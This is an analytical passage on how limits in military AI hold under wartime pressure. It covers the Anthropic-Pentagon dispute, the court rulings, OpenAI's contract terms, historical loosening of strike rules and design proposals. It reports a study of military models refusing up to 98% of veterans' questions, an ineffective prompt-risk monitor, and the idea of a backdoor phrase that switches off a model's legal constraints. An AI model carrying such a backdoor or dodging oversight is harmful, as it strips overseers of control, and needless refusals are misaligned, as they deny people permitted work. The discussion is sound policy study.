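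Anthropic and OpenAI both cited foreign adversaries to explain why they supply the military. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2026), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said the country had to defend itself against "autocratic adversaries like China and like Russia", and OpenAI gave a similar reason for its agreement with the Pentagon. That reasoning would make it harder for both companies to keep their limits if an enemy began using autonomous weapons successfully against American troops.

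In Afghanistan, the complaint came from soldiers, who described fire missions that their headquarters had refused. In this dispute, it came from Trump and Hegseth. Trump wrote that Anthropic was putting "AMERICAN LIVES at risk", but neither he nor Hegseth named an operation that the two limits had hindered. Amodei wrote that, to Anthropic's knowledge, the limits had not slowed the military's adoption of its models.

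Michael cited one incident, in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael took the executive's questioning as a sign that the company might disable its software. He didn't identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the contractor's use of Claude, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection to it.

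### Contract terms and trained refusals

The two limits existed only as promises in a contract. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not enforce them technologically and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. Once Anthropic has delivered a model, it can't alter it or shut it down. To update the model, Anthropic has to supply a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The military version of Claude had a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything.

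The Pentagon therefore worked hard to remove a limit that was only a promise and could not itself have stopped it from doing anything. Such a promise can still have an effect, because lawyers advise against breaking contracts, contractors don't want to lose access to a product, and an employee who sees a breach can report it. Michael also seems to have worried about what a supplier with strong views might build into its next model.

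Press coverage blurred the difference between a contract term and a trained refusal. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restricted the two uses through both its contracts and safeguards in its models. That may be true of the commercial version, but Lin called the Pentagon's usage policy "a purely contractual limit".

Trained refusals have caused trouble for government users. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix the problem. A contract would not have helped, because permission to ask a question doesn't make the model answer it. If Amodei had signed on 27 February, the Pentagon's rights would have changed at once, but not the behavior of its copies of Claude. Whoever controls a model can, however, reduce its trained refusals.

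### What the courts decided

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

Lin ruled on 27 August on the government's use of the first law, which covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, and its main argument was that it didn't trust the company. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. She pointed out that the government was also discussing work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos, which it would be unlikely to do if it suspected the company of sabotage. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also blocked Trump's government-wide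 ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can hear challenges to it. In April that court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges based their decision on weighing a financial risk to one company against interfering in how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". The war with Iran therefore helped the Pentagon in court, although the dispute began before the war.

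On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product in order to "deny" its function. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical commentary from a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, says the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilful control and "deny" to mean declining to allow something. Neither meaning requires a bad motive, and the judges wrote that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

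Anthropic argued that it had no way to switch Claude off. The majority answered that the company shapes every new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". This is a fair point, especially since Hegseth wanted each new model within 30 days. A customer that keeps replacing its models depends on the supplier's decisions, even if the supplier can't change the copies already in use. But the Pentagon depends in this way on any company that trains its models, so the point doesn't explain why only Anthropic was a risk.

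Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deceptive and subversive acts and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its own terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation. If the ruling stands, the Pentagon can impose that designation on a company that keeps an unwelcome limit, a much harsher step than taking its business elsewhere.

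Both courts can be right about what their statutes cover, and the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the statute before her. They disagree about why Hegseth acted. Lin found that he was retaliating for criticism, whereas the D.C. Circuit majority found that he had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term he considered essential. The record contains evidence for both. Hegseth had demanded the term for months, as the majority's finding would suggest. But Lin's finding is supported by his public accusation of "arrogance and betrayal" and by his ban on the company's unrelated business with contractors, which did nothing to get another supplier to accept the term.

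On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree. Morse's reason, given in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), was that the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

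Meanwhile, Anthropic remained shut out of Pentagon contracts. In March the Pentagon had ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days. Contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere. After the September ruling, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggested that contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, which would go well beyond what the designation requires. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

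### The terms OpenAI, xAI and Google accepted

OpenAI accepted the term "all lawful purposes" but claimed its safeguards were stronger than Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes part of the contract. The table compares that wording with Anthropic's terms before the ban.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Uses within Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon | All lawful purposes |
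| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The model may not "independently direct" them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data |
| Where the model runs | On systems run by the Pentagon and its contractors | Only in the cloud, behind filters that OpenAI runs |
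| What the supplier can see or change after delivery | Nothing | OpenAI can update the filters and check that the Pentagon respects the limits |

OpenAI's clause on weapons is much weaker than Anthropic's. It forbids only what some other rule already forbids, so if no law or policy requires human control over a given weapon, the clause permits the model to direct it. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so later changes will not loosen it. The published wording supports this more clearly on testing, where it cites the January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, than on human control, where it gives no date for the policies that might require it.

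The clause on surveillance is stronger. OpenAI and the Pentagon added most of it on 2 March, after a public backlash. The Decoder reports that users pushed Claude above ChatGPT in Apple's App Store during the backlash. The clause covers the purchased data that worried Amodei and excludes the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), which would need a separate agreement. However, it prohibits only intentional or deliberate surveillance, which leaves room for argument about information on Americans that an agency collects while looking for something else.

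OpenAI relies mainly on technical control. It doesn't supply models that run on a drone or other device in the field, and it argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need such a model. This restriction rules out only some designs, because a weapon with a good enough connection could in principle take its instructions from a data centre. Ukraine, for example, controls drones over a satellite link. OpenAI's filters might block such requests if they detected them. The company would also have security-cleared engineers working with the government.

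If OpenAI describes the arrangement correctly, its limits are engineered, unlike Anthropic's. The Pentagon said it feared that a supplier might disable a model during an operation, but then signed a contract that gives OpenAI more control over a running system than Anthropic had. Perhaps it trusted OpenAI more, or cared mainly about the words "all lawful purposes", which leave the final decision with the government. Amodei thought the controls would do little and called them "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff.

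OpenAI says its remedy for a breach is to end the contract. That would be drastic in wartime, and after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a company that did so might expect a designation of its own. OpenAI could update its filters more quietly, but a filter that blocked a lawful military request would restart the same dispute.

xAI and Google have disclosed much less about their terms. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, mention plans to put xAI's Grok model on both classified and unclassified networks. Hegseth's remark that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns suggests that some accepted any lawful use without much resistance, though he did not say which. The January memo also required that language in future contracts whatever a supplier preferred. At Google, more than 100 employees asked the company's chief scientist,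 Jeff Dean, for limits like Anthropic's. Without the wording of the two companies' contracts, nobody outside can tell whether they contain restrictions or how either company would enforce them.

### How several suppliers weaken each one's limits

A customer with four suppliers isn't bound by any one company's limits, as it would be with a single supplier, because it can take each request to a company that allows it. The only uses it can't get are those that all four refuse, so Anthropic's exclusion of autonomous weapons didn't protect anyone from an autonomous weapon built on another company's model.

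To get a model without a particular limit, the Pentagon needs only one supplier to drop it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of four suppliers has a 70% chance of keeping the limit under pressure, and that they decide independently. The chance that all four keep it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. With ten suppliers it would be about 3%.

Real companies don't decide independently. A company that sees a rival give way knows that refusing will now achieve less and still lose it the contract. The designation meant a company could lose much more by refusing. But researchers move between these companies and share many of the same worries, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic. OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company. If all of them had insisted on the same minimum, the Pentagon could not have used one company's concessions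 to pressure another, though it could still have turned to a new supplier or a model whose parameters anyone can download.

Replacing an AI model takes time, which gives its supplier some temporary power. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, and the Pentagon needed up to six months to remove them even after its secretary, Pete Hegseth, had called the company a danger. Hegseth's memo was designed to shorten this delay. If systems can exchange one model for another "at commercial velocity," the next company's refusal would matter for less time.

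Buying from several suppliers is sensible because it lowers prices and protects the military if one company fails. But it also weakens the limits that suppliers set, even if nobody intends it to. It does not affect limits that the government sets itself, because the government can apply the same rule to every model it buys.

### The autonomous-weapons directive and proposals in Congress

The Pentagon already has a rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, which it last revised in January 2023. It requires the weapons to be designed so that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many of these weapons before development and again before use. But the directive doesn't prohibit fully autonomous weapons or require a human to approve each attack, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review if the military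 need is urgent.

People who think the directive is adequate can point out that it requires realistic testing, which is the right response to Amodei's worry about reliability, and that it applies no matter who built the software. A flat ban like Anthropic's would need a definition of an autonomous weapon, and Tan found disagreement over what that is.

The Pentagon can change the directive. In a January memo, Hegseth told officials to bring existing AI policy into line with his strategy and created a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements that are not in statute. On its face, this power could extend to the directive. If a supplier relies on Pentagon policy to define what its model may do, the Pentagon can loosen that limit unless the contract specifies an earlier version of the policy.

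In 2026, senators proposed statutory limits on military AI. A statute would avoid several problems with suppliers' terms. If Congress banned a use, every contract allowing "any lawful use" would exclude it, and the Pentagon could not get around the ban by changing suppliers. A statute would also answer the Pentagon's best objection to Anthropic, because elected representatives would have set the limit.

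Legislators would have to define "mass surveillance" and "autonomous weapon" precisely enough for a court to apply the terms, a precision that neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's contract needed. They would also have to make the Pentagon comply, which Congress has struggled to do with its laws on civilian protection. Breaches of a ban on certain uses of AI would be hard to detect, since the evidence would often be on classified networks that few people in Congress can inspect.

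## What carries over from orders to code

An armed force can put the same restriction in an order or in software, but wartime pressure may not affect the two in the same way. ICRC's *Autonomous control is human control* (2018) gives one reason to think it might. It argues that people still control a weapon that selects its own targets, because they can make "broader, more policy-like decisions" beforehand and leave software to apply them to each target. The attacker's legal duties stay the same. On this view, a strike rule in code is a decision a commander made in advance, and anything that leads commanders to change their decisions can also lead to changes in the code.

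That article is about legal responsibility, though, and does not address how long limits last. Apart from the launchers and satellite terminals in Ukraine, there is almost no public record of how engineered limits hold up in a long war. The comparison below and the predictions that follow from it are therefore inferences, mostly from Afghanistan and Iraq.

### Past loosening as edits to the strike rule

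The illustrative strike rule permits a strike if the system has identified the target, the target is not on the no-strike list, planners expect no more than N civilian deaths, and either friendly troops are in contact with the enemy or an officer of rank k approves. Most American changes since 2015 correspond to editing one part of this rule.

| What happened | Edit to the strike rule | Tests that remain |
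|---|---|---|
| Iraq, by early 2016: the casualty cut-off value rose from zero to 10 or more in some areas | Raise N | All |
| Mosul, early 2017: lieutenant colonels received authority that brigadier generals had held | Lower k by two ranks | All |
| Afghanistan, October 2017: Jim Mattis dropped the proximity requirement | Delete the condition on contact and approval | Identification, no-strike list, N |
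| Strikes outside war zones, from 2017: some plans required only "reasonable certainty" of not harming civilian men | Accept a less certain estimate of civilian deaths | All |
| Pentagon, 2025: most of the civilian-harm staff left | None | All, with older data |

After all these changes, the weapon would still identify its target, check a list and compare expected deaths with a cut-off. A spokesman could truthfully say it had limits, much as General Votel could tell Congress in 2017 that the United States had not relaxed its rules of engagement.

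Small edits can also add more strikes together than they would separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 requests pass the tests on identification and the no-strike list. Planners expect at most 3 deaths each in 80 of them and 4 to 10 each in the other 20. In half of each group, either troops are in contact or an officer of rank k approves. With N at 3, the rule permits 40 strikes. Raising N to 10 would permit 50, deleting the condition on contact and approval would permit 80, and doing both would permit all 100. The edits would add 10 and 40 strikes separately but 60 together, and two officials who each approve one edit may not notice the 10 strikes that only the combination permits.

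Editing a formula can also introduce errors that rewriting an order usually does not. If a programmer deleted only the words "friendly troops in contact", every strike would need an officer's approval, making the rule stricter. Deleting the approval requirement as well would loosen the rule more than Mattis did, because General Nicholson still decided which of the newly permitted targets to attack.

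### Pressures that should carry over

When a machine withholds fire and a soldier dies, his friends will know about it, as the survivors of Ganjgal did. The machine may also keep a log that could show within minutes which condition had failed, whereas investigators took months to explain why the artillery had stopped at Ganjgal. Such a log would have helped McChrystal if it showed that his directive had not been the obstacle. But if a limit did block the shot, the soldier's family could learn from the log exactly which line of code to campaign against. It would still be impossible to identify the people the limit had saved.

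AI developers are already hearing a version of the soldiers' complaint. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the military AI company EdgeRunner AI, reports that models refused up to 98% of the questions that US Army veterans had written as realistic and common. It argues for "zero refusals". The veterans chose questions that models seemed likely to refuse, so the figure does not show how often models would refuse a soldier in ordinary use. The paper also treats refusals only as a problem, which is how platoons under fire saw the limits in Afghanistan.

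Cautious settings are also likely to accumulate, as cautious orders did. Suppose analysts expect a strike to kill two civilians. The weapon's manufacturer, the company that installs the software and the regional headquarters each add a 50% safety margin to the estimate, without knowing about the others. The system then calculates 2 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 6.75 deaths and refuses the strike because N is 3. Each margin is defensible, but together they more than triple the estimate, and the crew will blame whoever set N. Companies have an incentive to limit this caution that nervous officers lacked, because a product that refuses too often loses sales.

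The argument about what the enemy is free to do already appears in debates about AI. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations use a supposed arms race with China to justify weaker safety standards for military systems. They contrast this with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had helped develop the Hiroshima bomb. During the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union, Starr still proposed limiting the risk from nuclear power to about 100 deaths a year per million people.

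Starr's example shows that a government can keep safety standards during an arms race. It is less reassuring about weapons, because a Soviet reactor with poor safeguards gave the Soviet army no advantage in battle, whereas an enemy weapon that fires without waiting for a human might give one. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) recommends that Congress set a minimum decision window for autonomous lethal engagements. This is probably the limit under discussion that is most vulnerable to the argument that the enemy won't observe it. A compulsory delay is a handicap in every engagement with a faster opponent, while a casualty cut-off rules out only some targets.

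Finally, the leaders who feel pressure to loosen limits will usually control the AI's settings. Common Dreams reported that Pete Hegseth, who promised to fight without "stupid rules of engagement", told a House committee in 2026 that the military would soon have a command dedicated to autonomous warfare.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons limits what such a command could use. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, notes that the latest version added a limit on geography to the existing one on time, so the department cannot field weapons that are "unbounded in time and geography". The directive also addresses interference by unauthorised parties, but the people who loosened the rules in Iraq and Afghanistan were authorised to do so. The locks on nuclear weapons have the same gap, since they can stop a thief or a rogue officer but not a president who orders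 an attack.

There is little evidence that the directive's senior review would slow down an official in a hurry. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Either no weapon had met the criteria or the department had waived the review. Most needs in a war are urgent, and Human Rights Watch (2023) counts the waiver for "urgent military need" among the directive's significant loopholes.

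### Where code differs from an order

Arkin and colleagues argue that because a robot has no life to lose, it can put civilians' safety ahead of its own survival, and that an ethical robot must. A drone could fly closer to check a window, or wait and risk being shot down, in situations where a pilot might fire. This should weaken the complaint that strict rules of engagement endanger troops.

Automating weapons may not much weaken the pressure to loosen limits, because the weapon's own crew was seldom in the greatest danger in the Afghan disputes. At Ganjgal, the artillery was at a base, while the trainers asking for its fire were in the valley. Automating the guns would not have made the trainers any safer or less angry. The complaint that limits endanger friendly troops should fade only where no such troops depend on the weapon, and even there leaders may loosen limits for other reasons.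 In 2017 the United States relaxed its rules for strikes in Yemen and Somalia, where it had few ground troops to protect.

Orders can also rely on people to recognise a case their author forgot. McChrystal told Felter and Shapiro that he wrote his directive to help sergeants and junior officers "understand the underlying logic", not to make their tactical decisions for them. A fixed formula can't use an explanation. Software with the rule "no munitions within 300 metres of a house" will block an illumination flare as reliably as a bomb, whereas many officers would allow the flare. The speed cap on Ukraine's Starshield terminals hampered interceptor drones in much the same way. A badly drawn limit will therefore fail more often in code than in an order, and complaints about it should build faster.

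O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, think such worries are out of date. Earlier legal scholars tended to assume a machine could follow a law only if somebody translated it into formal code, but current models learn from human language and can interpret vague terms. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan are right about language, and a good model could probably work out that McChrystal did not mean flares.

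But a model that otherwise follows its orders correctly can still apply them to the wrong building if it misidentifies what is on the ground. In early tests, the Pentagon's Maven software identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). Newer systems are presumably much better, but they can still make such errors.

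A software change can reach every unit at once, while McChrystal's directive spread unevenly. An infantry officer told Felter and Shapiro that the first directives were the hardest to embrace and that soldiers eventually "adjusted our attitudes and tactics". Software avoids that delay, and one battalion doesn't end up stricter than another because its commander is more cautious. But there is also less time to notice a mistake. US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, about ten times as many as they could have processed before Maven. If an edit wrongly let through one target in 200, that would mean about five on such a day, compared with one every two days at the old rate.

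Edits can also leave a much better record than orders, or a worse one. A system could log the old value, the new value, the time and the name of the person who made the change. Such a log would have settled most of the argument about whether the rules for Mosul had changed, but the force could classify it. If the limit is part of a trained model, a new version may behave differently without any single line an inspector could compare. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan also raise the possibility of a backdoor, such as a secret phrase that switches off a model's legal constraints for anyone who knows it.

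### Machines that refuse illegal orders

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan propose that the government use only AI agents that refuse to break certain core laws, at least for its most coercive domestic work, such as surveillance and policing. Their model is the soldier's duty to refuse an unlawful order. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which would break the law for whoever controls them and have no fear of prison. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) makes the case at length. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical assessment of the proposal, explains that it builds on the law of agency, under which people who act for someone else must still obey the law themselves.

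A weapon built this way would have one clear advantage over the strike rule, because its commander could not simply order it to go below the legal minimum. Arkin and colleagues also thought that an autonomous weapon should refuse an unethical order, and their governor was an early attempt to build one that could.

But law-following AI would not protect rules that are stricter than the law. Raising N, lowering k and dropping the proximity requirement can all be lawful, so even a weapon that followed the law perfectly would allow all three changes. It would not necessarily have spared the school in Minab either, since a machine relying on the outdated military label would have classified the attack as legal. Law-following AI is therefore a promising way to protect the legal minimum if its information is good, but the people who control the settings would still decide the contested limits above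 that minimum.

### Five predictions

These predictions concern any armed force that enters heavy fighting with adjustable limits in its weapons or targeting software and controls those limits itself.

| Prediction | Evidence for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The force will loosen at least one limit within two years | Iraq after 2014; Mosul within about ten weeks | After two years, every limit is as strict as at the start, or stricter |
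| The first loosening will change a number, a rank or a distance | Cut-off value, approval authority and proximity requirement | The first known change removes a category of protected site, such as schools |
| It will follow losses or a stalled campaign, not a new enemy atrocity | Mosul in 2016; Taliban gains before 2017 | It comes within a month of an atrocity, while losses and the front line are steady |
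| The government will not publish both the old and the new setting within six months | Unnamed officials disclosed the cut-off values for Iraq; Townsend called the details of his changes classified | It publishes both in time |
| Any tightening during the war will follow a publicised disaster | Azizabad, Farah and Kunduz | The force tightens a limit after a routine review of its logs, with no such disaster |

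The prediction about two years is the most likely to be wrong. It would have failed in Afghanistan after 2009, where ISAF made its written test for an air strike stricter. The prediction about publication is much safer because governments classify this sort of detail anyway, so we would learn little if it came true.

The last prediction matters most to engineers. People who want detailed logs hope a force will learn from them before anyone outside complains. If that happened even once in a major war, it would be good evidence that limits in code can work better than limits in orders.

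### Objections to the comparison

The evidence comes from very few cases, and nearly all of them are American. The United States fought in Afghanistan and Iraq far from home, with a free press and a Congress that could question generals. A country fighting for its survival might drop its limits much sooner, and one without a free press might never hear from bereaved families. Israel's reported changes in October 2023 fit the same pattern, but one more example doesn't show that the pattern is general. The Ukraine cases come from a different war, but the US government or an American company still controlled every limit.

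A more serious problem is that the cases attract attention because somebody loosened a rule or fought over it. That makes them poor evidence of how often rules are loosened, though they are still good evidence of how it happens. Suppose an army has 40 restrictive rules and loosens four of them during a war. A historian who studied only those four would conclude that wartime rules always get loosened, although 90% of them held. Nobody seems to have counted how many rules survived in Iraq or Afghanistan. The ban on gas largely held on Europe's battlefields in the Second World War, so limits can survive a desperate war.

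McChrystal's policy is a counterexample, because it outlasted both the complaints and his time in command. In the spring of 2010, an officer asked how long ISAF could go on "losing the tactical-level fight in the chase for a strategic victory". Yet Felter and Shapiro judge that the emphasis on accepting risk to spare civilians continued under Petraeus.

The most likely reason is that Petraeus also believed restraint would help him win. If so, a limit should last longer under pressure when the person who controls it thinks it serves the mission. Limits meant to avoid escalation or protect someone else's civilians would then be more vulnerable, and an engineer's explanation of why a limit exists would matter more than it appears to.

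Loosening can also correct a bad rule, as it did when Petraeus stopped subordinates from adding their own restrictions. Some refusals by military AI models are probably just as pointless. User complaints are often the only way to find these refusals, so a force that treated every complaint as an attack on its principles would keep bad rules as well as good ones.

A useful test of an edit is whether the limit's author would recognise it as what they meant all along. Allowing the flare passes that test. Mattis's 2017 change fails it, because the proximity requirement existed to rule out the kind of strike he permitted. That doesn't prove he was wrong, but the change was a new policy, and he could not have defended it as a repair.

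### What designers could do differently

Some of these problems have partial remedies. The self-defence exception that the strike rule needs is also the easiest way around its other tests, and units in Afghanistan were already claiming self-defence too freely in 2009. Without taking any time during the fight, a system could record who invoked the exception and what the unit was facing, then send the record to someone outside the unit afterwards.

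Each setting also needs a single owner. If one named commander controls N, and nobody below can add a hidden margin, crews will know whom to ask for a change and investigators will know whom to question. Without a single owner, responsibility can be unclear, as in the Starshield dispute, where the US government and SpaceX each pointed to the other. Arkin and colleagues would hold two people responsible for a rule in code, its author and whoever translates it for the machine. They note that badly worded rules of engagement have already contributed to soldiers' unnecessary deaths.

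Just Security compares six Senate bills from 2026 on some of the same issues. Senator Adam Schiff's would require a designated, legally accountable commander for each engagement or class of engagements. Kirsten Gillibrand's provides for audit mechanisms, and Mark Kelly's for the retention of records on targeting decisions. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would create a repository of incidents in which autonomous weapons or military AI failed. These measures are sensible, but as Just Security describes them, they mainly record attacks and malfunctions. Raising N from 3 to 10 is neither, so Congress could have a record of every strike without learning that a commander had changed the limit.

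A record of the settings themselves would fill that gap. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a design that comes close. It records who authorised each engagement and under which legal instrument, and it blocks any engagement outside the mission plan. The commander and a legal officer still make the judgements about distinction and proportionality. If the log also kept each version of the plan, a reviewer could see when the limits changed.

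Operators also need to know when limits change. In the prototype that Arkin and colleagues built, a screen shows operators every prohibition that has changed since their last training, and they have to acknowledge each one before the mission. Adding a notice for every loosened numerical limit would be easy, but it would be harder to stop tired crews from clicking through it without reading.

Changes to N could also expire. In the war against ISIS, commanders sometimes received a higher cut-off value for a single city block and a few hours. Software could do this by default, returning N to its old value unless the owner renewed the change and gave a reason. A determined commander could renew it indefinitely, but someone would have to decide again after the emergency had passed. This is probably the easiest of the lessons here to adopt.

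Legislators disagree about whether limits on autonomous weapons should be open to waiver. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would ban autonomous weapons that use lethal force without appropriate human judgement. The defence secretary could waive the ban only in "extraordinary circumstances", and only if the system's error rate was no higher than a human operator's. The Senate's draft defence bill has the same ban but no waiver.

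The person who decides whether to use a waiver is also the one under most pressure to use it, so the Senate's version looks better. It also sorts systems into two tiers by risk and sets a level of human judgement for each, which should leave the secretary less room to interpret the ban loosely. But a secretary who did so anyway might leave no record, whereas a waiver leaves a signed and dated document.

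None of these measures would keep the data current. Officials reportedly ignored software warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike. A designer could replace such warnings with a block on strikes against any building whose entry was more than, say, a year old, until an analyst had checked the entry. With few analysts left, the block would soon hold up hundreds of strikes, and the quickest way to clear the queue would be to raise the age limit from one year to ten.
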